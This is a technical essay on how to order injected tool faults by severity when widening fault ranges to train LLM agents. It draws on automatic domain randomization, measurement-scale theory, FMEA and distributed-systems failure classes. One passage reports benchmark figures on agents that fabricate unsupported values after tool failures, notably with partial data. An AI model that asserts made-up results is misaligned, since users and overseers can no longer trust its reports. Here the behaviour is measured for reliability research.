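# Ordering tool failures by severity in curricula that widen fault ranges

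## How range widening works and what tool faults are

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a database, a payment service or a mail server, and reading what they return. These tools can fail, for example when a network loses a reply, a service refuses a login, or a record comes back with a wrong number. To prepare an agent for these faults, developers can break its tools on purpose during training. They then have to choose which faults come first and how fast to add harder ones.

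In robotics, training starts in one simulated setting, and the range of settings widens each time the robot does well at the edge of the current range. These settings were mostly numbers, such as friction or object size, so "wider" had an obvious meaning. Tool faults mostly differ in kind, as a timeout and a permission error do, so a curriculum that widens a range of faults needs either a severity scale to order them or a way to manage without one.

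### Tool calls and fault injection

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool call as the name of a tool and the arguments to pass it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) also includes the outcome, writing a call as $(a, r, S, S')$, where $a$ is the action, $r$ is the response the agent receives, and $S$ and $S'$ are the true states of the world before and after the call. It defines a tool as atomic when $r$ faithfully matches the change from $S$ to $S'$. Real tools often aren't atomic, and the agent sees only $r$. A fault can therefore be in the response, in the effect on the world, or in both.

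Fault injection means causing such failures deliberately. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces its use on agents to older work on hardware and software faults and to chaos engineering, the practice of breaking parts of a live system to see whether the rest keeps working, which began with Netflix's Simian Army. For agents, the usual method is to put a layer of software between the agent and its tools. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built one for the Model Context Protocol, a common interface through which agents reach external tools. The layer acts as the tool server when dealing with the agent, and as the agent when dealing with the real server. It reads the tool name and arguments of each call and uses a seeded random draw to decide whether to inject a fault and which one. It then passes the call along unchanged, alters the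 response or its timing, or answers in the tool's place, and logs what it did. Neither the agent nor the tools need any modification.

A fault-injection layer's position limits the faults it can produce. The layer in *AgentCheck* (2026) changes the response that a tool call returns. Such a layer cannot produce a half-finished write, because the tool has already run when the layer acts. To alter what the tool actually does, an experimenter has to change the tool or its environment. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) changed the environment to produce permission errors in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They removed all access rights from a real file before the run, so the refusal came from the operating system rather than the injector.

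An experimenter also has to decide whether a fault persists when the agent retries. In the testbed of Kaynar and colleagues, a fault fires on the first call that matches a chosen tool and argument. After that, a timeout, which is a transient fault, clears on a retry with probability one half, while a permission error, which is permanent, never clears. The ToolMaze benchmark, from *When Tools Fail* (2026), classifies failures both by this distinction and by whether they are explicit or implicit. Explicit failures return a machine-readable error, while implicit ones return output with the right structure but the wrong content. Plainer names for these are signalled and silent faults.

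### A refund agent and five faults

*trajectory-judge* (2026) contains a task in which an agent handles refund requests for an online shop. Its rules include looking up the order before judging it, refunding exactly the authorised amount, and telling the customer only what the agent's observations support. A simplified version of the task needs four tools. `read_order` returns the order record. `issue_payment` sends money to the customer. `update_ledger` makes two entries in the shop's books, one for the cash going out and one for the refund against sales. `send_email` writes to the customer. If the order is an $80 lamp and every tool works, the customer receives $80 once, the two ledger entries match, and the email gives the right amount.

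When `issue_payment` times out, the agent receives an error message and no confirmation. The payment service may never have executed the request, may have executed it and lost the acknowledgement, or may still be working on it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) describes a sandbox in which the response is byte-for-byte identical in all three cases. Retrying is correct in the first case but pays the customer twice, $160 in total, in the other two. Checking the payment record before retrying catches a lost acknowledgement but not a request still in flight, because the record is still empty. An idempotency key, a label that makes the service treat a repeated request as the same request, prevents the second payment if the payment tool accepts such a key. A timeout on `read_order`, by contrast, only requires one more lookup.

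Malformed output is a response that breaks the expected format. For example, `read_order` should return a record in JSON, a standard text format for structured data, but the record stops partway, after the order number, the word "paid" and the digit 8. There is no error message, though the damage is visible in the text. The risk is that an agent fills in the missing part and refunds $8. Implementations differ considerably. Zhou and colleagues return malformed JSON on the first call only, whereas Kaynar and colleagues return the same corruption on every retry. Iannillo and colleagues' "invalid output" operator changes the type of a value, for example by putting a number where the format calls for text.

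A silent wrong result looks normal. `read_order` returns a complete, valid record, but the lamp's price has moved by 40 percent, to $112. The agent pays $112, enters $112 twice in the ledger and emails the customer about $112. These steps are consistent with one another but wrong, and only a second source, such as the record of the original charge, would expose the error. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) produces faults of this kind by keeping the type and shape of the true response and changing a number by 20 to 60 percent, removing an element from a list, or replacing a field with another value.

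The fourth fault is a partial write in `update_ledger`. The cash entry goes through but the refund entry does not, so the books no longer balance. Mansoor and colleagues point out that the status code may still report success. In their invoice task, a record can exist but lack required fields, so a check that looks only for the record passes. In Li's version, a batch of writes times out after the first half has gone through. A partial write can therefore occur with or without an error signal. In both cases, the obvious response of resending the whole batch would enter the cash payment twice, so the correct repair is to add only the missing row.

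Fault names in this literature do not always match the definitions above. The fault that Kaynar and colleagues call "partial success" truncates the data a read returns but leaves the stored data unchanged, so here it counts as a silent wrong result.

Last, `issue_payment` can return HTTP status 403, the web's standard code for a refusal, because the agent's account has no right to send money. The failed call changes nothing. If the refusal is permanent, the agent cannot complete the refund, and the correct recovery is to pass the case to a human and tell the customer that the money has not yet gone out. In the testbed of Kaynar and colleagues, retrying never clears a permission error. In *AgentRobustBench*, 401 and 403 errors replace only the result of the first call, and a model that retries correctly earns full credit. Permission errors are therefore permanent in the testbed and transient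 in *AgentRobustBench*, so the agent should use a fallback in the first and retry in the second.

Researchers have already trained agents with faults and other disturbances. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes runs in which a random share of tool calls returned an error message. The test performance of a model with three billion parameters stayed roughly steady at error rates up to 5 percent, but at 10 percent the model learned more slowly and ended up clearly worse. Zhou and colleagues trained a model of the same size on an even mix of 16 kinds of disturbance, such as typos and misleading tool descriptions, but no runtime faults. In both studies the mix stayed the same however well the agent was doing. An error rate that is too high early in training might suit the same agent later, and a curriculum can use the agent's results to decide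 when to raise it.

### Automatic domain randomization

This kind of range widening comes from a robotics project at OpenAI. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network entirely in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube with a humanoid robot hand, then ran it on a physical hand. Because no simulator matches reality exactly, the standard remedy was domain randomization, which randomly varies properties such as friction, mass and size during training so that the real world falls within the range of conditions the network has met. Engineers had to choose those ranges by hand and retune them against the robot. Automatic domain randomization (ADR) starts from a single setting and uses the network's performance to set how far each range extends.

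Let the simulator have $d$ adjustable parameters $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$. ADR keeps a lower edge $\phi_i^L$ and an upper edge $\phi_i^H$ for each, and ordinary training episodes draw every parameter independently and evenly from its current range:

$$\lambda_i \sim U(\phi_i^L, \phi_i^H), \qquad P_\phi(\lambda) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} U(\phi_i^L, \phi_i^H).$$

The edges move as follows.

1. Set both edges of every parameter to one calibrated value, measured on the physical robot. Each range now has zero width.
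2. Draw a value for every parameter from its current range.
3. Pick one parameter at random, toss a fair coin between its lower and upper edge, and replace its drawn value with that edge. This is the boundary test. The other parameters keep the values from step 2.
4. Run the current policy in the resulting environment and add its score to a buffer that belongs to that edge alone.
5. Once the buffer holds $m$ scores, take their mean and empty the buffer.
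6. If the mean is at or above a high threshold $t_H$, move the edge outward by a step $\Delta$. If it is at or below a low threshold $t_L$, move the edge inward by $\Delta$. Otherwise leave it. Return to step 2.

The published listing gives the widening move as $\phi_i + \Delta$ for either edge. Taken literally, this would raise a lower edge and so narrow the range. *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity* (2022), a later robotics paper that uses ADR, explicitly adds $\Delta$ to the upper edge and subtracts it from the lower edge.

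For the hand, the score was the number of successes in an episode, where one success meant flipping the Rubik's cube to bring a different face to the top or rotating one face by 90 degrees. Episodes ended after at most 50 successes. The thresholds were $t_L = 10$ and $t_H = 20$, with $m = 240$ and $\Delta = 0.02$. Half of all episodes were boundary tests, and their data was also used to train the policy. With $d$ parameters, the boundary tests are split among $2d$ edges, so each edge collects its 240 scores about once every $960d$ episodes. With thirty parameters, moving an edge by a single step of 0.02 takes about 29,000 episodes.

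To track how far the ranges have grown, Akkaya and colleagues use the entropy of the sampling distribution divided by the number of parameters. A uniform distribution of width $w$ has entropy $\log w$, so the measure reduces to the average log width of the ranges, in units of nats per dimension:

$$\mathcal{H}(P_\phi) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right).$$

It is negative when the typical width is below one, and minus infinity at the calibrated start.

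As an example with invented numbers, suppose the only parameter is a multiplier on the cube's friction, with a calibrated value of 1.0. Let $m = 4$, $t_L = 10$, $t_H = 20$ and $\Delta = 0.1$.

| Update | Edge under test | Scores | Mean | New range | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 1.0 to 1.0 | minus infinity |
| 1 | Upper, at 1.0 | 24, 19, 27, 22 | 23 | 1.0 to 1.1 | −2.30 |
| 2 | Lower, at 1.0 | 21, 25, 18, 24 | 22 | 0.9 to 1.1 | −1.61 |
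| 3 | Upper, at 1.1 | 9, 6, 12, 5 | 8 | 0.9 to 1.0 | −2.30 |

The first two means exceed the high threshold, so each moves one edge of the range outward. The policy does badly at friction 1.1, so the third update reverses the first. If the third mean had been 15, the range would have stayed at 0.9 to 1.1 while training continued.

There is good evidence that this works on robots, though it comes from few physical trials. On a simpler task, turning a block in the hand, Akkaya and colleagues trained one policy with hand-chosen ranges and another with ADR for the same length of time. Over ten trials each on the real hand, the policy with hand-chosen ranges averaged 2.7 successes and the ADR policy averaged 13.3. A much longer ADR run, with the widest ranges of all, averaged 32.0. A second experiment, more relevant to curricula, showed that growing the ranges gradually helped beyond whatever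 the final ranges contributed. Akkaya and colleagues froze the ranges that ADR had reached at four stages and trained new policies from scratch on each. ADR reached high performance much sooner than any of the frozen runs, and the wider the frozen ranges, the longer training took.

*DeXtreme* (2022) modifies the method by giving each parameter its own step size, lowering $t_L$ to 5, and discarding the stored scores whenever an edge moves, since they were measured on the old range. In October 2026, *EigenDEXplore* applied the method to sensor noise, action delays and physical properties, and measured progress by the same average log width.

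### What the algorithm takes for granted

ADR needs a parameter to be a number, because the algorithm adds $\Delta$ to it. The number needs an edge, a most extreme value so far, at which to run the test. And a small step has to change the task only a little, or a policy that has just passed at one edge will be lost at the next. (The next section states these conditions formally.)

Cube size, which OpenAI used to illustrate the method for general readers, meets all of them. The simulated cube measured 5.7 centimetres across, and its size varied as $5.7 \times e^{0.15\lambda}$, so one step of 0.02 in $\lambda$ changed it by about a sixth of a millimetre. By the end of training the range ran from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres, or roughly fifty net steps in each direction.

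Akkaya and colleagues write that the "vast majority" of their randomizations concerned a scalar, a single number. Their appendix shows that they found numbers to widen in every other case too. They used more than one parameter each for observation noise and action noise. For observations, one parameter set the size of the noise that stays fixed through an episode, and another set the size of the noise that changes at every step. Gravity is a vector, so they drew the direction of the disturbance at random and let ADR control only its size. One of the settings for the camera images was a count, the number of lights in the scene.

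Two cases come closer to the problem with tools. The first is the latency of the robot's actions, which came in whole time steps. The ADR parameter set how many different latencies were possible. With edges moving by 0.02, about fifty widenings pass before another latency is added, so the task changes in jumps. The second is the random network adversary, which stands in for unmodelled physical effects. At the start of each episode, a small neural network was given random weights, and its output disturbed the hand and the cube. ADR controlled how strongly the network could interfere, but the kind of interference was left to chance, and there was no attempt to rank the random networks.

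A broken finger joint is a kind of failure with no obvious amount to vary, and it does not appear in Akkaya and colleagues' list of training randomizations. They disabled joints only after training, in simulation, and found that the policy adapted in part but never fully recovered its performance. The refund agent's faults are mostly of this sort. An injector can raise numbers such as the frequency of timeouts or the length of delays, but different types of fault are not separated by numeric steps such as 0.02. A list that runs from timeout to permission error therefore has no edge at which to run a boundary test until somebody decides which end is harder.

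## What "severity" can mean and what kind of scale it needs

Before ordering the refund agent's faults by severity, a developer has to choose what severity means. It can refer to at least three quantities. Harm is the damage a fault does if nobody notices or repairs it. Difficulty is how much the fault lowers a given agent's success rate. Distance is how far the tool's response is from what a working tool would have returned.

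### Harm, difficulty and distance come apart

Suppose `read_order` returns $88 for the $80 lamp. The response is 10 percent off in one field and right everywhere else, so its distance is small. Nothing in the record looks wrong, so the agent will probably miss the error. If it does, the shop loses $8 on every order like this, with no error in any log. Now suppose the shop's systems are down and every call fails. The responses contain none of the correct content, so the distance is as large as possible. But the agent will almost certainly notice the failure, no money moves, and the right fallback is to stop and report the problem. The refund is late, which does little harm unless there is a deadline. The outage is much worse by distance, but the wrong price is worse by harm and by how hard the fault is to notice.

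Real agents show the same split. Kaynar and colleagues graded each run as correct, as an honest failure, or as a fabrication, meaning that the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value as fact. Permission errors were the hardest of their nine fault types, with 6.6 percent of runs correct, 78.1 percent honest failures, and 15.3 percent fabrications. When a tool returned only part of the data, 39.5 percent of runs were correct, but 38.3 percent were fabrications. If the harm comes from fabrication, partial data is the more harmful fault, even though agents handle it correctly more often.

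A second experiment varied only what the tool returned, keeping the tool, the moment of injection and the fault's persistence fixed. Partial data, the response closest to the truth, left 42.0 percent of runs correct. A message that the data was unavailable left 60.5 percent correct, and an empty result fell in between. So a response nearer to the correct one can be harder to handle, though the size of the effect depends on the agent. For DeepSeek-V4, a reasoning model, the fabrication rate was 25 percent with partial data and zero with the "unavailable" message. For the small Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 37 and 33 percent.

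Distance, too, can be measured in more than one way. *Tools Fail* (2024), which studied whether language models reject wrong answers from a faulty calculator, measured it both as the numerical difference and as the difference between the written symbols, and found a correlation of only 0.49 between the two. For example, changing 123 to −123 adds one character but changes the value by 246, while changing it to 119 alters two characters but changes the value by 4.

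According to the philosopher Brian Ellis, two independent ways of ordering things measure the same quantity if they always give the same order (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Measurement in Science*). Harm, difficulty and distance do not always give the same order, so a developer has to specify which one a severity scale measures. For range widening it has to be difficulty, because the boundary test scores the agent's success. Harm is a good reason to include a fault in training, but it is little help in deciding when to introduce the fault.

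Distance may still help predict difficulty. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) builds its severity scale on roughly this idea. It scores each type of disturbance to a tool call by how much information it degrades, and often creates a heavy disturbance by adding others to a medium one. Before any model was run, the software checked that the scores rose from light to medium to heavy. Across seven models, average success fell from 97.9 percent with no disturbance to 86.9 percent at the light level, 72.4 percent at medium and 49.1 percent at heavy.

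The scale worked on average, but not always within a single kind of disturbance, because a heavy failure with an explicit error could be easier to classify than an ambiguous mix of stale or partial results. The levels also can't be compared across kinds of disturbance, since "heavy" is relative to each kind. Averaged over light, medium and heavy, success was 93.0 percent when tools had unfamiliar names and 14.2 percent when evidence was missing from the returned result.

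### Four types of scale

If a developer defines severity as difficulty and numbers the faults from 1 to 5, the conclusions those numbers can support depend on the type of scale. The standard classification comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose 1946 paper *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* sorts scales by how much the numbers can be changed without losing information.

| Scale | Changes that lose nothing | Familiar example | Example from tool faults |
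|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Numbers on football shirts | Fault types |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Light, medium, heavy |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Degrees Celsius | Clock time when an outage starts |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length | Delay in seconds |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* shows how people can infer too much from numbers. An object at 60 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as one at 30, because the Celsius zero is arbitrary. When people rate their agreement from 1 to 7, the step from 5 to 6 may not equal the step from 6 to 7. Stevens later added absolute scales, such as counts and probabilities, which allow no transformation of their values.

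*ReliabilityBench* contains numbers of both kinds. Its fault intensity is the probability that a tool call fails, so an intensity of 20 percent is double one of 10 percent. Its perturbation level, which applies to the wording of the task, is a sum of weights for different kinds of change. Swapping in synonyms gives 0.1, adding reordering and distractors gives 0.2, and adding paraphrases and corrections as well gives 0.3. The second level is twice the first only because of the weights *ReliabilityBench* uses.

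Stevens also offered a quick check. A scale is not interval if it still serves its purpose after its values are squared, and it is only nominal if any two values can be swapped freely. Light, medium and heavy can be numbered 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 4 and 9, but not 2, 1 and 3, so they form an ordinal scale.

Some critics have found this scheme too permissive and others too strict. The physicist Norman Campbell took the first view and denied that ordering things counts as measurement. The representational theory of measurement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the most influential mathematical theory of the subject, takes a middle position. It accepts a numerical scale when the relations among the numbers mirror observable relations among the things measured.

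Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, think Stevens's scheme forbids too much. They retell a story in which a professor is accused of selling freshmen football shirts with unusually low numbers. The numbers are only labels, yet a statistician averages them, and the average bears on the accusation. They argue that which arithmetic makes sense depends on the question, and that statistics the scheme forbids are often useful in practice. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ranks is often fruitful.

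In a curriculum, the type of scale matters only because of how the training algorithm uses the numbers. Ranks are enough for an algorithm that only checks which of two faults is harder. ADR also moves the edge of a range by a fixed step and samples evenly between edges, and both operations depend on the distances between severity values.

### The risk priority number

Engineers have long treated ranks as if the distances between them were meaningful. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways a product or process can fail and rates each one from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. The team then multiplies the three ratings into a risk priority number and works on the failures with the highest numbers first. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, examined the method in two hospitals and concluded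 that the multiplication is invalid because the ratings are only ranks.

The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different products, and 24 combinations share the product 60. Ratings of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, as do 8, 3 and 8, but raising severity, the first rating, by one point increases the first product to 256 and the second only to 216. *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) describes a hazardous car defect that occurs without warning and a flaw in fit and finish that both have a risk priority number of 360.

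The same thing would happen to a severity index for tool faults. Suppose a developer rates faults from 1 to 5 for harm and for difficulty and multiplies the two ratings. A partial write with harm 3 and difficulty 3 scores 9, and a wrong price with harm 2 and difficulty 4 scores 8. The gap between difficulty 3 and 4 has no set size, so the developer could equally have numbered the difficulty levels 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. The wrong price would then score 10 and rank above the partial write, even though neither fault has changed.

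Wheeler instead writes the ratings side by side as a three-digit code, with severity first, and sorts the codes. This uses only the order of the ratings, but it gives each rating strict priority over those after it, so a rare, easily detected failure with code 511 outranks a common, undetectable one with code 455. *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign*, on the handling of surgical specimens, still uses the product of the ratings.

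Shebl and colleagues also compared the hospital teams' ratings with incident reports. Every matching incident was recorded as "no harm" or "minor harm", while the teams had mostly rated the same failures between 5 and 7 out of 10. Seven of the 22 relevant incidents involved missed doses, which neither team had listed. The sample is small, and the teams may have been rating the worst case. Still, these mismatches are a reason to distrust a harm ranking of tool faults based only on what a developer can imagine.

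### Four conditions for widening

Let $S(\pi, x)$ be the success rate of policy $\pi$ on a fixed set of tasks at fault setting $x$, counting correct recovery as success. Let $x \preceq y$ mean that setting $y$ is at least as severe as $x$. For range widening to work on a fault setting, four conditions must hold.

1. Any two settings can be compared: for all $x$ and $y$, either $x \preceq y$ or $y \preceq x$.
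2. Success never rises as the setting increases: if $x \preceq y$, then $S(\pi, x) \ge S(\pi, y)$.
3. Some step is small enough that success falls only slightly: for a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$ and every $x$ below the maximum, there is a $y$ beyond $x$ with $S(\pi, x) - S(\pi, y) \le \varepsilon$.
4. The order survives learning: the same ordering $\preceq$ meets condition 2 for every policy $\pi_0, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$ that training passes through.

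Fault types on a nominal scale fail the first condition.

Monotonicity, the second condition, means that an agent that passes at the edge of the range can be assumed to handle everything inside it. If the middle is harder than the edge, the range grows past settings the agent can't handle. Friction can make a task harder in both directions, since a cube can be too slippery or too sticky. ADR handles this by giving each parameter two edges, so "increase" means moving away from the calibrated start in either direction. A tool fault usually starts from a working tool, so one edge is enough.

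A natural tolerance for the third condition is the gap between ADR's widening threshold $t_H$ and its narrowing threshold $t_L$. If a step lowers a passing score by less than $t_H - t_L$, the new edge still scores above $t_L$, and the range stays the same while the agent practises. A larger drop can make the range narrow again immediately, and it may then alternate between two settings.

Zheng and colleagues' data include a drop of this kind, for disturbances that removed evidence from a tool's result. Of the 48 test cases at each level, 23 light, 25 medium and 1 heavy were solved by at least one of the seven models. Training may not be able to fix part of this drop, since a human annotator found the answer fully or partly recoverable in only 7 of 20 heavy cases.

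The fourth condition is the hardest to check in advance, because training is meant to change what the agent finds difficult. An experiment by Kaynar and colleagues suggests how much one skill can affect a fault's difficulty. Their setup normally blocked agents from changing a file's access rights. When they lifted the block, DeepSeek-V4's success on permission errors rose from 9.7 to 81.9 percent, above its 67.6 percent average over all faults in the normal setup. Llama-3.1-8B's success rose only from zero to 4.2 percent. The same fault was near the easy end for one agent and near the hard end for the other. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models rather than one model before and after training, but a curriculum that teaches such a skill could change how its own faults rank by difficulty.

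### Can success rates supply the order?

One objection is that a developer could rank any finite set of fault types by running the agent on each type and sorting them by success rate. Because success rates are numbers, the ranking would be complete, and Conditions 1 and 2 would hold automatically.

A severity ranking measured on one agent and one set of tasks would hold for that agent on those tasks, but we can't tell from it whether the order holds for another agent, other tasks, or the same agent a week later. Even for the original agent, the ranking may not be stable. In Kaynar and colleagues' results, the share of correct runs ranges from 6.6 to 60.0 percent across nine fault types, but six of the nine lie between 55.3 and 60.0. With roughly 200 runs per type, six equally difficult faults would typically spread over about eight percentage points by chance, so the order within that group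 means nothing. They also ran each fault only on the tasks it was compatible with, so the ranking mixes the difficulty of the fault with the difficulty of the tasks.

Sorting doesn't produce small steps either. The two hardest types in that list, permission errors and failed logins, are 26.7 points apart, with no fault type halfway between them to add next.

The objection is right that some comparisons may hold widely. Partial data caused more fabrication than any other fault type in all four agents that Kaynar and colleagues tested. How much of a difficulty ranking carries over is an empirical question, and the measured rankings come in a later section. A developer could also re-sort the faults after every stage of training to match what the agent currently finds difficult, but this would abandon the fixed order that range widening relies on.

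### What uniform sampling and entropy assume

Suppose, generously, that five fault levels have a reliable order that holds throughout training. A developer codes them 1 to 5 and uses ADR's sampling rule, which draws a number uniformly from the current range and applies the highest level whose code doesn't exceed it. When all five levels are in use, the range runs from 1 to 6, and each level gets a fifth of the draws.

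Now the developer renumbers the levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The order is the same, so nothing has changed on an ordinal scale. But the range now runs from 1 to 32, and the fifth level covers everything from 16 up.

| Level | Share of draws, codes 1 to 5 | Share of draws, codes 1 to 16 | Entropy with range up to this level, codes 1 to 5 | Entropy with range up to this level, codes 1 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
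| 1 | 20% | 3.2% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 20% | 6.5% | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 20% | 12.9% | 1.10 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 20% | 25.8% | 1.39 | 2.71 |
| 5 | 20% | 51.6% | 1.61 | 3.43 |

Under the new codes, the agent spends more than half its training on the worst fault. The upper edge also takes sixteen moves to cross level 5 with a step of 1, whereas under the old codes it crosses any level in one move.

Changing the severity codes can even reverse a comparison based on entropy, the average log width that ADR uses to track progress. Suppose curriculum A covers levels 1 to 4 and a range of delays 2 seconds wide, while B covers levels 1 and 2 and a range of delays 5 seconds wide. With the codes 1 to 5, the widths are 4 and 2 for A and 2 and 5 for B, so the entropies are 1.04 and 1.15, and B counts as broader. With the doubled codes, A's first width becomes 15 and B's becomes 3, so the entropies are 1.70 and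 1.35, and A counts as broader.

Changes that an interval scale allows do not cause these problems. If every code $x$ becomes $ax + b$ with $a$ positive, uniform draws stay uniform and every log width shifts by $\log a$, so comparisons between curricula do not change. ADR's sampling and its progress measure therefore need at least an interval scale, although the four conditions for moving an edge involve only order and the size of the drop in success.

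Robotics involves some choice of this kind too. Akkaya and colleagues made cube size an exponential function of the number they sampled, and a linear function would have given a different mix of sizes. But size is a continuous physical quantity, so they could take steps as small as they liked with either formula. A ranked list has nothing to sample between levels 4 and 5, whatever codes the levels have.

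A developer might still number the faults 1 to 5, sample evenly and get a good agent, as Velleman and Wilkinson would expect. Training a second agent with the same faults numbered differently would show how much the result depends on the numbering. Drawing each included level with equal probability removes that dependence, though splitting one level into two would still change the mix of faults.

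## Ordering faults by their properties

A ranking of faults based on an agent's success rates is specific to that agent. If faults could be ranked by their definitions alone, a developer could set the order before any training run and use it for every agent. Engineers of distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate by exchanging messages, have had such a ranking for decades.

### Failure classes that contain one another

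In *The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing*, Barborak, Malek and Dahbura rank the ways one of the computers can go wrong, from the most restrictive class to the most general.

| Class | What a faulty computer may do |
|---|---|
| Fail-stop | Halt, and alert the other computers |
| Crash | Halt or lose its internal state |
| Omission | Fail to send or receive some messages |
| Timing | Finish a task too early, too late or never |
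| Incorrect computation | Give a wrong result for correct inputs |
| Byzantine | Anything, including sending conflicting messages to different computers |

Each fault class contains the one before it. A crash is a permanent omission, because a halted computer misses every later message. An omission is a timing failure, because a reply that never comes is infinitely late. Barborak and colleagues define incorrect computation to include errors in timing as well as value, so it contains timing failures. The Byzantine class includes every fault.

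Containment matters because tolerance passes down the chain. Treat a class as a set of behaviours, and let a design $D$ tolerate a class if it works under every behaviour in it. If $F$ is a subset of $G$, then

$$\big(\forall b \in G:\ D \text{ works under } b\big) \;\Longrightarrow\; \big(\forall b \in F:\ D \text{ works under } b\big).$$

Suppose a storage service keeps two copies of its data and reads the second when the first doesn't answer. Two copies are enough if a copy can fail only by staying silent. If a copy can also return a wrong value, the service needs three copies and a majority vote. The vote also handles a silent copy, because the other two still agree. *Atomic broadcast* (Cristian, Aghili and colleagues, 1995) similarly widens the range of faults in steps. It derives a family of protocols for keeping identical data on several computers, first for omission failures, then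 for timing failures, and finally for Byzantine failures that digital authentication can detect.

Tolerating a wider class of faults takes more computers. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, says that a system whose computers must agree among themselves needs $k+1$ of them to survive $k$ crashes and $3k+1$ to survive $k$ arbitrary failures. The additional computers can also fail, so the more cautious design can be less reliable when the failures turn out to be crashes. In Powell's example, a unit fails on average once in five years and the mission lasts ten hours. If every failure is a crash, both units of a two-unit system fail during the mission with a probability of about 5 in 100 million, while a four-unit system built to survive one arbitrary failure loses two or more units with a probability of about 31 in 100 million.

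### Why a trained agent doesn't inherit the guarantee

The implication above depends on the system tolerating every behaviour of a faulty component. An engineer can prove that a voting scheme works no matter what a single faulty copy returns. Nobody has such a proof for a language-model agent, which was trained on a sample of faults and succeeds on some share of them.

An average over a wide class says little about a narrow class inside it. Let an agent succeed on a share $s$ of runs with faults drawn from $G$, and let a share $p$ of those draws come from $F$. Even if the agent handles everything outside $F$ perfectly, its success rate on $F$ alone only has to satisfy

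$$s_F \ge 1 - \frac{1-s}{p}.$$

If the agent succeeds on 90 percent of draws overall and half the draws come from $F$, it must succeed on at least 80 percent of the faults in $F$. If only a tenth of the draws come from $F$, the agent could fail on every fault in $F$ and still reach 90 percent overall.

The second difficulty is that different faults may require different actions. Voting handles a copy that returns nothing and a copy that returns false answers in the same way. But the refund agent should retry a payment refused with a temporary 403 and hand over a case refused with a permanent one. An agent trained only on permanent refusals could learn to hand over at the first 403, because retrying never works, and would then fail on temporary refusals. Retrying once and then handing over would pass both tests, but training on permanent refusals alone would not reward the retry.

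The chain also ranks what a designer has to allow for, not individual faults. A Byzantine computer may behave perfectly for years, and the class of wrong results includes a price that is one cent too high. A curriculum injects particular faults, and containment between classes does not make a particular wrong price worse than a particular timeout.

### Where the chain branches

Some classes of failure do not fit neatly into the chain. Decentralized Thoughts (2024), a blog on distributed computing, describes computers whose outgoing messages may be lost and computers whose incoming messages may be lost. Both classes lie between crash and omission, but neither contains the other. A computer that restarts with its memory wiped is also hard to place, because its later replies can be wrong, not just missing.

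Incorrect computations include timing failures only if the definition covers late replies with the right values, as well as wrong values delivered on time. Powell lists failures in time (stopping, omission, early, late) separately from failures in value (signalled and non-signalled). According to Freiling and Armknecht's summary of Powell's earlier work in *Attacker Models and Assumption Coverage*, the combinations form a lattice. A lattice is a partial order, so some pairs can be unranked, but any two elements have a smallest element above both and a largest below both. "Late but right" and "on time but wrong" are unranked relative to each other, and the smallest class above them allows either or both.

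In *Communication Predicates*, Hutle and Schiper (2007) object that the classical ranking leaves out whether a fault is permanent or transient. They classify faults by this property and by whether they can affect any computer or only a fixed subset. Of the four resulting classes, permanent faults in a fixed subset are the most restrictive, and transient faults that can affect any computer are the most general. Hutle and Schiper do not rank the two classes in between.

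### Four attributes of a tool fault

A standard taxonomy of dependable computing goes further and gives up the single chain. It classifies failures from four viewpoints:

- Domain: the content is wrong, the timing is wrong, or both.
- Detectability: the system signals the failure or doesn't. A signal can also be a false alarm, when nothing has failed.
- Consistency: all users see the same wrong service, or different users see different things.
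- Consequences: from minor, where the damage is comparable to the benefit of working service, to catastrophic, where it is vastly greater.

In the taxonomy, only the last viewpoint has severity levels, and their number and definition depend on the application. One system might grade failures by outage length, and another by how much data they corrupt and whether it can be restored. These levels measure harm, which is the wrong quantity for deciding when to widen a range.

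For tool faults, four attributes with two values each are more useful. In each attribute, 0 stands for the value that seems milder and 1 for the one that seems worse.

1. Signal: an error reaches the agent (0), or the response looks normal (1).
2. Persistence: a retry can clear the fault (0), or no retry can (1).
3. State: the failed call left the world unchanged (0), or it changed something (1).
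4. Fallback: another tool or source can finish the step (0), or none can (1).

The signal attribute is what the taxonomy calls detectability. The ordering omits consistency because a single agent reads each response, and domain because neither a late response nor a wrong one is milder in itself. The ToolMaze benchmark from *When Tools Fail* varies fallback as well as signal and persistence. Some of its tasks offer only one path, so the right response to a permanent fault is to stop cleanly. Others offer equivalent tools, where the fault affects whichever one the agent calls first but leaves the substitutes working. The state attribute follows from Mansoor and colleagues' distinction between response and effect.

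Handing a case to a human doesn't count as a fallback in this list. The refund agent can do that after any fault, so it can't help tell the faults apart.

### The dominance order

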